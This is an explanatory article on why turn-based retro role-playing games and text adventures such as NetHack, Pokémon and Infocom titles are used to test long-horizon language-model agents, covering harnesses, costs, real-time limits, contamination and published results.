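# Turn-based retro role-playing games as tests of long-horizon language-model agents: why they are chosen and what they measure

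## The games, and how a language model plays one

Turn-based role-playing games from the 1980s and 1990s have become a common test for language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to act step by step towards a goal. In a role-playing game, the player controls one or more characters who grow stronger by winning fights and finding equipment. The game tracks their health, strength and skills as numbers. In a turn-based game, nothing happens until the player's next input, so a model that needs a minute to write out its reasoning is at no disadvantage. Researchers and hobbyists use these games to see whether a model can pursue one goal through thousands of actions, when a mistake in the first hour may not prove fatal until the tenth.

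Much of this work uses NetHack, a 1987 game that volunteers still develop. NetHack is a dungeon crawler, a role-playing game in which the player explores underground levels full of monsters and treasure. It belongs to a subgenre called roguelikes, named after Rogue (1980), which set the pattern. Roguelikes are turn-based and have two rules that matter for testing. The first is procedural generation, which means that the program uses random choices to build new levels for each game, so players cannot memorise the map. The second is permadeath, which means that the character's death ends the game and the player cannot return to an earlier save. A number called the seed fixes the random choices. Two agents that start from the same seed with the same character face the same first level, and testers can rule out memorised layouts by picking seeds that an agent has never met. An episode is one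 game, from the start to death, victory or a cut-off.

Rogue itself is a shorter and simpler hunt through a dungeon for an amulet. In Pokémon, a Japanese series that began on Nintendo's Game Boy in 1996, the player catches and trains creatures and wins badges by beating a series of rival trainers. 金庸群俠傳 (The Legend of Jin Yong Heroes), a 1996 Chinese game, is set in a world that combines Jin Yong's martial-arts novels. Unlike roguelikes, Pokémon and 金庸群俠傳 keep the same maps from one playthrough to the next, and losing a fight does not permanently erase the player's progress.

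Testers also use the text adventures that the American company Infocom published in the 1980s, 25 of which make up the Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests*. The player types commands in ordinary English and reads a description of what happened. These are not role-playing games, since the player advances by solving puzzles, mostly without building up a character. They are included here because they are also long and nothing happens until the player acts. According to the Center for AI Safety, a game can take some human players over 30 hours and requires hundreds of precise actions.

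### NetHack

To win NetHack, the hero must start at the top of a dungeon of more than 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, and climb back up with it. Leaving the dungeon with the Amulet leads to five final, very dangerous levels, the four Elemental Planes and the Astral Plane. On the Astral Plane, the player must find the altar of the hero's own god and offer the Amulet there. The god then raises the hero to the rank of demigod, which is why players call a win an ascension.

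Before setting out, the player gets or chooses one of thirteen roles. A Valkyrie is a hardy fighter, while a Tourist arrives with a lot of gold, some maps and an expensive camera. The official guidebook, *A Guide to the Mazes of Menace* (Raymond and Stephenson, 2020), explains the screen, which is the same for every role. It is a grid of keyboard characters in which `@` is the hero, `>` is a staircase down, `%` is something edible and most letters are monsters. A line of text at the top reports events, such as a bat's bite, and two lines at the bottom give the hero's condition, including hit points (the damage the hero can still take), depth and hunger. Nearly every command is one or two keystrokes, whereas text adventures use words for both commands and results.

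NetHack is difficult because it has many items and monsters that interact with one another. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli et al., 2020) reports over 450 items and 580 types of monster, and gives the example of Medusa, whose island every hero has to get past. The water around the island rusts metal armour and ruins scrolls, unless the hero has greased the armour and the bag that holds the scrolls. A kraken in the water can seize and drown the hero unless their armour is greased. If the can of grease is cursed, the grease goes on the hero's hands instead, and they drop their weapon. Medusa's gaze kills at once, so the hero needs to cover their eyes with a towel or reflect the gaze back at her with a mirror. A player who left a mirror behind on an early level may not learn that it was useful until many levels later.

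The game is what researchers call a long-horizon task, one that takes hundreds or thousands of dependent actions, so that early choices matter much later. Küttler and colleagues estimate that an expert's winning game usually takes tens of thousands of turns and that an average winning game can take hundreds of thousands. The number of turns can be smaller or larger than the number of actions the player takes. Throwing a dagger takes three keystrokes (throw, which item, which direction) but only one turn, while a single command to run east may take a dozen turns.

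### One turn of an agent

A language model takes in text, and in some cases images, and writes text. To play a game, it needs software, usually called a harness, that shows it the game and carries out what it writes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. As the book describes it, the harness builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and tracks the state of the task. It also runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing, so nobody has to pass messages between the model and the game.

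*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) is a set of six game environments, including NetHack, that connects a model to each game through a simple harness. In NetHack, the harness first sends the model the rules and a list of permitted actions, such as "north", "far east", "eat" and "pray", most with a short explanation. It then sends an observation containing the game's latest message, a description in words of the hero's surroundings, the map in keyboard characters, the hero's condition and the hero's inventory. Suppose the hero is hungry and carries a food ration under the letter d. The model answers "eat", and the harness converts the word into the right keystroke and passes it to NetHack. NetHack prompts for the item to eat, the harness sends that prompt to the model as the next observation, and the model replies "d". Time passes in the game only after this second reply, when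 the hero begins the meal and any nearby monsters get their moves. The harness then sends the model the updated screen. If the model names an action that does not exist, the harness reports the error and plays a default move, such as doing nothing, so that the game can continue.

The model retains nothing of the game between calls. Its only information about the episode so far is the text the harness sends, which must fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can read at one time. Paglieri and colleagues stayed well within this limit by sending only the last 16 observations and omitting old equipment lists and old readings of the hero's condition. With that setting, the text no longer includes a locked door that the hero passed twenty observations ago. A game of NetHack runs to tens of thousands of turns, so for most of the game the text covers only a small fraction of what has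 happened.

Harnesses also differ in how much play each model response controls. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) presented NetPlay, the first agent to play NetHack with a language model and no training on the game. NetPlay's model writes down its thoughts and then chooses a ready-made skill rather than a single key. Skills include going to a given room, picking up an item and exploring the level. Ordinary code carries out the skill, keystroke by keystroke, until it is finished or something important happens, such as a new monster coming into view, the hero's health running low or a trapdoor dropping the hero to another level. The harness then describes the new situation and asks the model to choose again. One response can therefore cover a long stretch of play, and the model has fewer chances to walk into a wall, but the code does part of the playing.

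### From learning programs to language models

NetHack entered AI research before language models could play it. The NetHack Learning Environment, which Küttler and colleagues released in 2020, wraps the unaltered game in an interface for reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. The interface delivers the screen as arrays of numbers and accepts 93 actions. Küttler and colleagues wanted a game that needed little computing power to run at high speed and that a program could not beat by rote. They had in mind the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the best method relied largely on memorising sequences of moves, which worked because the game responded identically each time.

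Küttler and colleagues then checked that NetHack prevents this. Agents trained on a small set of seeds scored well on those dungeons and badly on 100 others, but the gap was small once the training set reached 1,000 seeds. After a billion steps of training, the basic agents averaged 748 points as a Monk, 573 as a Valkyrie and 11 as a Tourist. Human winners score from the low hundreds of thousands into the tens of millions. Küttler and colleagues said they would count the environment as solved when an agent won ten games in a row with random characters on unseen seeds, which they thought was out of reach for the foreseeable future. Until then, they recommended comparing agents by the game's own score.

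The following year, the same circle of researchers ran the NetHack Challenge, an open contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, from June to October 2021 with $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could use any method, including training a neural network or writing the rules of play by hand, and separate prizes for these two approaches allowed a direct comparison. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports 483 entrants and 631 submissions. The organisers gave the agents the full keyboard and rotated the hero's role, race and gender, so an agent that played well only as a Valkyrie would do worse overall. In the first phase, each submission played 512 games within two hours. The best went on to a second phase, where each played 4,096 games. The organisers ranked submissions by number of ascensions, with median score as the first tie-breaker.

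No agent ascended in more than half a million evaluation games, according to the NetHack Challenge website, so the tie-breaker decided the ranking. Hand-written bots took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best agent in the neural track. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the advantage of hand-written agents at over four times. The figures may differ because RAPH, which won the neural track, was a hybrid that used a trained network for fighting and hand-written code for everything else, and leaving it out makes the neural side look weaker. Both sides were a long way from winning. Hambro and colleagues rate 5,300 as only just above a beginner's score, and the average human ascension in their sample of 20,000 scored 6.98 million. However, one in twenty of AutoAscend's Valkyries passed 30,000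 points.

AutoAscend needed a lot of game-specific code to get even that far. One part of the program reads the screen and keeps a full record of the game, including every level visited, every item seen and where it lay, the age of each corpse, and the prices in shops. The other part chooses among strategies, each a block of code for one kind of situation, and a more urgent strategy can interrupt a less urgent one. Combat interrupts exploration when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts combat. In a fight, the program scores each of 34 possible actions and takes the highest. The hero eats fresh, safe corpses until full, eats carried rations when hungry, and prays when fainting if at least 500 turns have passed since the last prayer. Jeurissen and colleagues summarise the overall plan as staying on the first level until the hero reaches experience level 8 and then going down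 fast.

All of this is knowledge that people already had about NetHack and wrote into their bots. Hambro and colleagues considered it the main advantage of the hand-written bots. A programmer can write a routine for finding a certain town, but a learning program has to discover such a plan from rare, delayed rewards, and nobody had a good way to give it the advice in the game's wiki. Both winning teams with hand-written bots had planned to enter the neural track, but switched when their rules worked better. The organisers of the NetHack Challenge later listed open problems, including whether an agent could learn from that plain-language advice.

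A language model trained on guides to the game already has their advice when it starts to play, but at first this helped very little. Jeurissen and colleagues ran NetPlay, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, for 20 games as a Valkyrie, and it averaged 285 points. AutoAscend averaged 11,342 over 100 games in the same role, about forty times as much. A third agent, which used NetPlay's skills but followed seven fixed rules instead of a language model, averaged 250. The model's choices therefore added almost nothing to what the skills could do by themselves, and the skill for exploring a level was AutoAscend's own method. When the researchers gave the model written tips, some of them from AutoAscend's strategy, its average over ten games rose to 405, still less than 4% of AutoAscend's.

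The models mostly had the information they needed but failed to act on it. When Paglieri and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether eating rotten food is dangerous in NetHack, it answered correctly, yet when it played the game it often died from eating rotten food. The reinforcement-learning programs of 2020 had to discover how NetHack works, and bot writers had to write enough of it down. A language model has to use what it can already explain, at the right moment, thousands of times in one episode. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) reports the first recorded ascension by a language-model agent, but still gives the gap between knowing what to do and doing it as the reason the game is a useful test.

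## What makes a game worth choosing

The gap between knowing what to do and doing it is one reason to test a model on NetHack. People who build game tests give several others, not all of which favor the same game. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gives Epoch AI's full list of criteria. The research group wanted a game that was somewhat obscure, mixed strategy with tactics, took a long time to play and ran on text, so that weak vision would not be the main cause of a poor score. It chose Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Testers who use old role-playing games give similar reasons, usually a few at a time, and add practical ones, such as how easily the game runs on a modern computer.

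A game can be chosen on principle, for what a score would mean, or for practical reasons, such as how much work and money it takes to get a score. A game that is cheap and convenient to run can still be a poor test.

### Depth, openness and hidden rules

A deep game has many rules that interact, and choices whose effects arrive much later. It exposes failures that a short exam cannot, since an agent can make one sensible move after another and still have no plan. According to Paglieri and colleagues, the agent tests of 2024 involved no more than a few dozen rounds of interaction. They estimate that a person needs years to master NetHack. The easiest game in their set, a small grid world called BabyAI, takes about ten turns, and people master it in seconds. *Letting Claude Play Text Adventures* rejects maths problems as "too one-shottable" and chatbots as too interactive, in favour of something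 "hands-off and long-horizon".

A long game does not always require careful planning. A Pokémon player who loses to a rival trainer can train for another hour and try again, so most mistakes lose the player only time. In NetHack, death is permanent, and *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes the game as having "a brutal intolerance for error". Formal ratings can miss this difference. In *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), eight people graded twelve video games from 1 to 3 on the abilities each game requires. A game gets the top grade for long-term planning if the player has to plan more than three actions ahead. A single Pokémon battle could meet that standard, and so could carrying a mirror through twenty levels of NetHack to use on Medusa.

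Deep games are slow and expensive to run. D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters*, which tests models as referees of a fantasy role-playing game, lists nine current models with median reply times of 3.5 to 26.1 seconds and costs of 0.1 to 10 cents per player action. If a winning game of NetHack took 30,000 model calls at those rates, it would last between 29 hours and nine days and cost between $30 and $3,000. The actual cost could be higher, because long games tend to require long prompts, or lower, if the harness covers many turns with one call.

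Testers limit costs by running fewer games or shorter ones. Paglieri and colleagues could afford to run OpenAI's o1-preview on only one of their six games, NetHack. The Center for AI Safety stops each text adventure after 500 steps. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Game Boy and DOS games from the 1990s, running each model once per game. It found little variation between runs in the three games it checked, but nearly all the scores were zero, which left little room for variation. For NetHack, Küttler and colleagues ask researchers to report an average over 1,000 games. That suits fast reinforcement-learning programs, but few people who pay for every model call could afford it.

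An open game offers several routes and no fixed order, so the tester can see whether an agent sets sensible goals for itself. In the brief for *jy-crpg-bench*, a benchmark that uses 金庸群俠傳, the developer tells each model that the game is an open world and "what you do with it is yours to decide". The hero wakes up inside the world of Jin Yong's novels and has to find the novels to get home. Along the way, the player can recruit characters, learn their martial arts and explore in many different orders. NetHack is open in a narrower sense, because the goal never changes, but the player can try different roles and explore side branches of the dungeon, such as the Gnomish Mines, or skip some of them.

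Open-ended runs are hard to compare. One agent may visit a dozen places while another spends the same hours turning a weak companion into a strong fighter, and nothing in the game ranks one above the other. *jy-crpg-bench* counts milestones, which are fixed events such as reaching a certain place, instead of scoring a win. Any list of milestones brings back some of the order that an open game lacks. The developer's instructions do too, because they send every model to fetch a compass first and say that seeing five places roughly is better than spending a whole run in one room. Park and colleagues gave up openness to make models easy to compare. Their Pokémon Red runs end at Brock, the first gym leader, and the score is the share of twelve story events that the agent has triggered. The comparison therefore covers only a short and fairly linear stretch of the game.

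In a cryptic game, the player has to discover some of the rules by trial and error, so testers can see whether an agent makes a guess, tests it and drops it if it fails. Most buildings in 金庸群俠傳 stay shut until the hero has the compass, and a locked entrance looks the same as an open one. The game also keeps a hidden morality score for the hero. Some characters refuse to join a hero whose score is too low, but certain paths require a score within a particular range, so a higher score is not always better. NetHack has so many such secrets that Ryan and colleagues list "extreme information scarcity" among the reasons people find it hard.

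Failures in a cryptic game are hard to interpret. An agent that keeps circling a locked building may be reasoning badly, misreading the picture, or missing a convention that players in 1996 learned from the manual. According to the developer of *jy-crpg-bench*, runs that produce nothing nearly always fail by standing still, rereading the same dialogue or circling a building that the hero cannot enter. The brief therefore includes the original handbook's advice and a list of traps. This help makes the runs more informative but the game less cryptic. Human players also use outside help, and Ryan and colleagues describe reading NetHack's source code as practically a rite of passage.

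Testers also prefer a game that people have written little about, because a model that has read a walkthrough may be recalling the answers instead of working them out. Epoch AI asked for an obscure game for this reason, and *The Brave Wanderer* switched from a famous Pokémon game to a recent fan-made one. But fewer people have built tools for an obscure game or recorded how well they play it. Küttler and colleagues point to a public server with over five million human games of NetHack, a record that no obscure game can match.

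### Time to think

A turn-based game waits for the player to move, so an agent's score depends on its judgement and not its reaction speed.

Models act more slowly than people in action games. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) found that in games that keep running while the player decides, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) measured a median of 6.1 seconds per call for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, even at a low reasoning setting. A game running at 30 frames per second advances 183 frames in that time. A shot that was far away in the image sent to the model may hit before the reply arrives, and the agent cannot act again until the next call finishes.

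Tang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both ran each of their tasks in real time and with the game frozen while the model was thinking. On Tang and colleagues' 50 web and game tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 70% of the time with the game frozen and 14% in real time. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 24%. Zhao and colleagues sorted 120 browser games by what happens to a player who does nothing for a minute. In the games where an idle player loses health, a life or the whole attempt, GPT-6.1 Sol with an earlier harness called VISTA won 56.7% of the time with the game frozen and 16.7% in real time.

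Park and colleagues found a larger drop in StarCraft II, a war game in which both sides move at once. Against the hard computer opponent, three models won between 75% and 100% of their games when the game paused for them, and none when it did not. GPT-4o mini took 19.6 seconds per step, GPT-4o 27.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.2. Against an easy opponent, only GPT-4o kept winning in real time. GPT-4o mini lost despite being faster, so speed was not the only factor.

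Faster computers would close only part of the gap, because some of it comes from the length of the models' reasoning. Tang and colleagues also tried a clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens (word fragments) a model wrote, regardless of server speed. Under this clock, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 30% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 34%, less than half their success rates with the game frozen. A higher reasoning setting helped all six models in the comparison when the game was frozen, but only some of them under time pressure. Answering quickly was not enough either, as Jev 1.13, which replies in under a second, succeeded on all three tries in only 8% of the tasks.

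Anyone who wants to test judgement with a real-time game has to alter the game. Zhang and colleagues made a version of their benchmark that pauses during each model call "to disentangle reasoning ability from reaction time constraints". *V-MAGE* (2025) also pauses simple action games while the model decides, about every 100 milliseconds of game time. *Claude Plays DOOM* (Skyforest, 2026) describes Andrea Ricci's hobby project, which advances the shooter Doom a few frames at a time and sends those frames to Claude Sonnet.

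Zhao and colleagues object that pausing changes the task. Ordinary Doom players never have to dodge bullets one still picture at a time, so the players' results are no longer a fair comparison. Pokémon Red doesn't need to be paused, and Zhang and colleagues list it among the few games in their set that don't require real-time responses. Pausing also doesn't remove the other difficulties. The best models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 completed 0.48% of the benchmark in real time and 1.6% of the paused version, which had fewer games.

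A model can also get around the delay by writing a program that plays the fast parts. With AutoPILOT, Zhao and colleagues' harness, a model writes a short controller that watches the screen and presses keys until it finishes or meets a situation it cannot handle. Over all 120 games in real time, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 68.6% of the time with this harness and 38.3% with VISTA. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model an hour to write a bot that then plays StarCraft: Brood War matches. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of its games against three of the top human-written bots. Both setups are good tests of programming, but they show less about how a model would choose each move itself.

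Because a turn-based game waits for each move, a score also doesn't show whether an agent can act quickly. An agent that plays NetHack well at a minute per move may still be too slow to book a cinema seat before someone else takes it, which is the kind of task that Tang and colleagues set. A tester can also set a time limit on a turn-based game. One edition of *jy-crpg-bench* gives each model 20 minutes and ends the run early if ten minutes pass without a key press. At 6.1 seconds per call, an agent gets fewer than 200 calls, and at 26.1 seconds it gets 45, so a slow model sees much less of the game even though no enemy attacks while it is thinking.

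### Practical reasons and nostalgia

Old games show text or simple graphics, which makes an agent less likely to fail because it misreads the screen. Paglieri and colleagues found that some models played worse when they received an image along with a text description. *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* uses the Infocom game Zork I partly because language models started out with text, so a text game should not be too unfamiliar to them. Whether a simple display is an advantage depends on what the tester wants to measure. Zhang and colleagues send only the raw screen image because perception is one of the abilities they want to test.

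Emulators, programs that imitate an old console or computer, run these games unmodified on modern machines and let a tester send keys, capture the screen and pause the game. The games also need little computing power, which was one of Küttler and colleagues' reasons for choosing NetHack. Paglieri and colleagues wanted lightweight games so that other researchers could afford the benchmark, and iwhalen's *Rogue-Bench* runs on the user's own computer. Low computing needs matter somewhat less now than they did in 2020. A reinforcement-learning program that trains for a billion steps needs a fast game, but when a language model takes six seconds per decision, nearly all the time and money goes on the model, and a slower game would add little to either.

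Exact records of play are easy to keep. The NetHack Learning Environment comes with a viewer that replays recorded games at any speed, and *jy-crpg-bench* publishes a video of every run, so other people can check a claim of success. These games also have definite endings, so nobody has to judge whether an agent has finished.

A distant ending helps a game stay useful as a test as models improve. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that models which could barely beat this turn-based card game a few months earlier now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting. They win up to 20% at the hardest setting, so the game is still useful for comparing them. Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers partly because models were weak at it, but has seen the best models play better on average than the median human since the release of GPT-6 Astra. NetHack can still measure some improvement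 after a model's first win, because players can adopt official extra restrictions, such as finishing the game without ever wearing armour.

Repeatable seeds make comparisons fairer, but some seeds are much easier than others. Ryan and colleagues write that earlier wins by bots and AI agents depended on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles. One win on a hand-picked seed is therefore weaker evidence than a few wins on seeds drawn at random. Reloading a save would undo permadeath, so Küttler and colleagues forbid it during testing.

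Some people choose a game because they are fond of it. Wilson, the chief executive of the software-testing company Antithesis, traces the company back to a lunch at which a colleague proposed a program smart enough to beat NetHack. Hobbyists building an agent for Dragon Quest, a Japanese role-playing game from 1986, wanted a simple game that was easy to emulate, and they also loved the name of its American release, Dragon Warrior. Fondness for a game doesn't by itself make it a worse test, but fans wrote guides to the games they loved and often made the emulators and memory maps that testers now find convenient. Testers who pick the most convenient game will therefore tend to pick one that is covered heavily in models' training data.

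### Six games against the criteria

All six games in the table wait for the player's input and have an ending, so the columns cover the other criteria. The grades are rough and relative to the other games in the table.

| Game | Depth and late consequences | Openness | Rules to discover by trying | Scarcity of guides | Screen | New layout each game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | High | Medium: one goal, many ways to reach it | High | Low: guidebook, wiki and source code | Keyboard characters | Yes |
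| Rogue | Medium: a shorter game with fewer items | Low: down for the amulet and back up | Medium | Low | Keyboard characters | Yes |
| Pokémon Red | Low to medium | Low to medium: badges come in a mostly fixed order | Low | Very low | Simple pictures | No |
| 金庸群俠傳 | Medium to high | High | High | Medium: community guides, mostly in Chinese | Pictures with Traditional Chinese text | No |
| Dragon Quest | Low to medium | Medium: strong monsters limit where a weak hero can go | Low to medium | Low | Simple pictures | No |
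| Infocom games | Medium to high: an item left behind can block the ending | Varies by game | High: mostly puzzles | Low: official hint booklets and walkthroughs | Text only | No |

No game does well on every criterion. NetHack is cryptic to play, but very few games are better documented. Its random levels limit how much this helps an agent. Küttler and colleagues note that the wiki explains how things behave but is "not a step-by-step guide", so an agent that knows all about Medusa still has to reach her alive with the right equipment. Rogue also generates new levels, and its runs are shorter and cheaper, but it gives the agent less to plan for.

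Pokémon Red is widely known and has simple rules. Its map never changes, so a walkthrough can guide a player through the whole game. The game can still test whether an agent can navigate and keep going for thousands of steps, but it is a weak test of working out unknown rules. The Infocom games have much harder puzzles, and because they are pure text, an agent cannot fail by misreading images. However, each puzzle has a fixed solution that anyone can look up.

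金庸群俠傳 is the most open of the six games and has the fewest guides in English. But the agent has to read Traditional Chinese from a 320 by 200 pixel image, so a poor run may be due to misreading the screen rather than bad planning. Even for this game, the developer's brief includes a table of coordinates from community guides. A well-known game is acceptable for testing whether an agent can carry out a long plan, but not for testing whether it can work out rules that nobody has explained to it.

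## Scarce documentation and what the model already knows

Contamination is the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data. For games, those answers may be walkthroughs, wikis or source code. In Infocom's treasure-hunting game Zork I, for example, the player has to discover that a bolt on a dam's control panel can be turned with a wrench, but only after the right button is pressed in the maintenance room. A newcomer might spend an hour on this, but Infocom's official hint booklet gives the answer in a few lines, and full walkthroughs are available online. A model that learned the answer in training can fetch the wrench straight away, and its score then reflects memory rather than the discovery the tester wanted to measure.

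Knowing a game's rules is different from knowing its solution. It is a rule of NetHack that Medusa's gaze kills, and part of the solution to Zork is knowing which button to press before using the wrench. A player with either kind of knowledge must still recognize when to apply it and remember details such as where the wrench is. A model playing an obscure game lacks the solution and perhaps some of the rules. How much this changes its score depends on whether models were playing the famous games from memory.

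### Famous games, with and without hints

TextQuests, the set of 25 Infocom games, gives some evidence on this because each model plays every game twice, once without hints and once with the complete official hint booklet in its prompt. Both runs include the text of the documents that came in the game's box, since some puzzles are impossible without them. A run ends after 500 commands or when the model finishes the game. The score is the share of labelled checkpoints on the way to the ending that the model reached. The model has no outside tools, but its prompt contains the run's full history, and it can return to any earlier position with a restore command.

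These are some of the results from 2025, averaged over the 25 games:

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Gain in points | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% | 33.4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 34.1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 14.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 8.6 | 0 |
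| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 1.1 | 0 |

No model finished a game without the hints. Putting the hint booklet in the prompt roughly doubled the scores of the strongest models, so they could not play from any memory of the walkthroughs as well as they could from the booklet. Memory may still account for part of GPT-5's 37.8%. *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* assumes that models have probably trained on transcripts of Zork, and the runs do not rule that out.

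Derek James, a blogger who tests models on text adventures, has suggested two reasons why models do badly at Zork despite the many walkthroughs available. Walkthroughs may be rare in the training data, or models may find it very hard to turn someone else's description of a game into moves. The results at the bottom of the table support the second explanation, at least for weak models. When given the hints, Claude Haiku 3.5 gained about one point and Llama 4 Scout rose only from 4.8% to 7.7%, so a memorised walkthrough would have been little use to either.

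Contamination becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because a walkthrough doesn't help a model that can't follow it but could get a stronger model through most of a game. A tester who found in 2024 that a famous game was safe to use because models still played it badly would have to check again with each new generation of models.

Even with the booklet, GPT-5 finished only five games. Allowing 800 commands instead of 500 raised its progress from 71.2% to 75.1%, so the command limit explains little of the shortfall. The Center for AI Safety reports that as prompts grew past 100,000 tokens, models treated items they had never touched as already picked up, walked in loops, and increasingly repeated old actions instead of making new plans. In Zork I, models named the Studio as the place where they had dropped a matchbook, when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. In Wishbringer, most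 models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just typed, which were still in the prompt. All the leading models also had trouble with the maze in Zork I, one of the best-known puzzles in the genre.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did over 10% better with the restore command than without it. This is weak evidence that much of their progress came from trial and error, since a player who remembers the solution has little reason to go back and try something else.

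Those models are now more than a year old, but the games are still used as tests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from December 2025, lists text adventures among the five tests behind the text ranking on the center's dashboard of leading models. Scores on famous games can also rise quickly even when their documentation hasn't changed. Slay the Spire already had plenty of guides before the jump in win rates that Chen reported. Newer models may have been trained on more of those guides, but they must also have become better at playing.

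### An obscure card game

Epoch AI took the opposite approach with Earthborne Rangers. Its test, EBR-bench, measures whether a model gets better at an unfamiliar game by playing it repeatedly, and a model that had memorised good play would have nothing to learn. The model gets the rulebook, a card database and a map, so it only has to work out a strategy. In the version published in July 2026, the model played the first five days of the game's story 10 or 30 times, depending on the setting, and could keep notes. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so the model could experiment in the rest. The maximum score was 21 objectives. An experienced human had reached about 20, and Epoch AI guessed that a new player would get between 0 and 8 on a first attempt.

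GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no sign of learning. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat the previous year's models, but only because they started from a higher score. Much of the trouble came from fatigue. In Earthborne Rangers, the player's deck of cards is also their health. Each point of fatigue removes a card, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, which allows around 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round and got 7.7 rounds, not far above the 5.3 that random play allows. They tended to rush towards objectives and leave dangerous creatures and obstacles in place.

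The models also practised badly. The best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst, so an intelligent player would try many decks before the scored playthroughs. The models tried few, and Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as fast as it could to get to the scored ones.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The models completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives but remained far below the expert. As with the Infocom hints, good advice in the prompt was not enough for the models to play well.

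More specific advice helped more, however. In late July, Epoch AI replaced the guide with one that recommends a particular deck and lists the steps to take, and scores rose by more than they had with the first guide. The first guide explained how to play well, but the model still had to work out what to do on each turn. The new guide left less to work out. For the same reason, a step-by-step walkthrough in the training data is likely to distort a test more than a wiki page about monsters.

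The finding that models did not learn from practice held for only a few months. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI's regularly updated benchmark page, describes a "massive spike in performance" with GPT-6 Astra. The model had found that one card let it bypass most of the game's problems with fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how powerful it was, and the best human in the comparison group also relied on it. Epoch AI banned the card in September to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of one trick.

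That trick is some of the best available evidence on contamination. Epoch AI says the internet has almost no useful advice on how to do well at this version of the game, so Astra probably worked the trick out itself. A tester could not have concluded this from a famous game, because the model might have learned the trick from an online forum.

Epoch AI now measures learning more directly. It compares a model's best scored result from a run of ten playthroughs with its best result when it has only two and must score immediately. In July, the difference was either indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with the longer run in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Whatever a model knows from training should help it in both runs, so the difference is a better measure of learning than the score.

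Even this comparison depends on the software around the model. When a model's history gets too long, the system replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Summarising at a lower threshold raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, about the same gain as from the first strategy guide. Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch AI hired, praised the game but criticised the set-up for note-taking and compaction, which it thought kept models from showing all they could learn. It also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI declined to make the agents tidy their notes because it considers keeping notes in order part of the skill it wants to measure. Choosing an obscure game rules out prior knowledge as the reason for a high score, but a low score could still result from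 compaction or poor notes rather than a failure to learn the game.

### Games written for the test

A tester who writes a new game can be sure that no walkthrough existed beforehand. James did this in April 2026 with a Zork-style dungeon, described in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*. It has 10 rooms, 8 objects that the player can take and 11 that stay in place, and the player needs three keys to get out. The hardest puzzle is a rotating chamber with two openings. The player has to find a handle, carry it to a crank in another room and turn the crank until the chamber's openings line up with the neighbouring doorways. In its own room, the crank visibly moves only a diagram on the wall, and earlier models tended to treat changing the diagram as the goal.

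In June, James summed up the agents' performance as "They Still Suck", even though the harness gave them a good deal of help by then. His *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games* reports that an agent could edit a map, a list of hypotheses and a diagram of causes and effects, and had to consider before each action which move would teach it the most. Claude Fable 5 worked out the rotating chamber in two of three trials but did not finish the game. In August, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 became the first to escape, taking 76 turns compared with 48 for a perfect game.

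This result shows that an agent can finish an adventure it could not have looked up, but it is a single success in a very small game. James had also adjusted the harness the night before, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the new model. Although the map was new, keys, cranks, lanterns and riddles are standard in the genre, so a model trained on many text adventures can make a fair guess at what to try with a magnifying glass, even in a game it has never seen.

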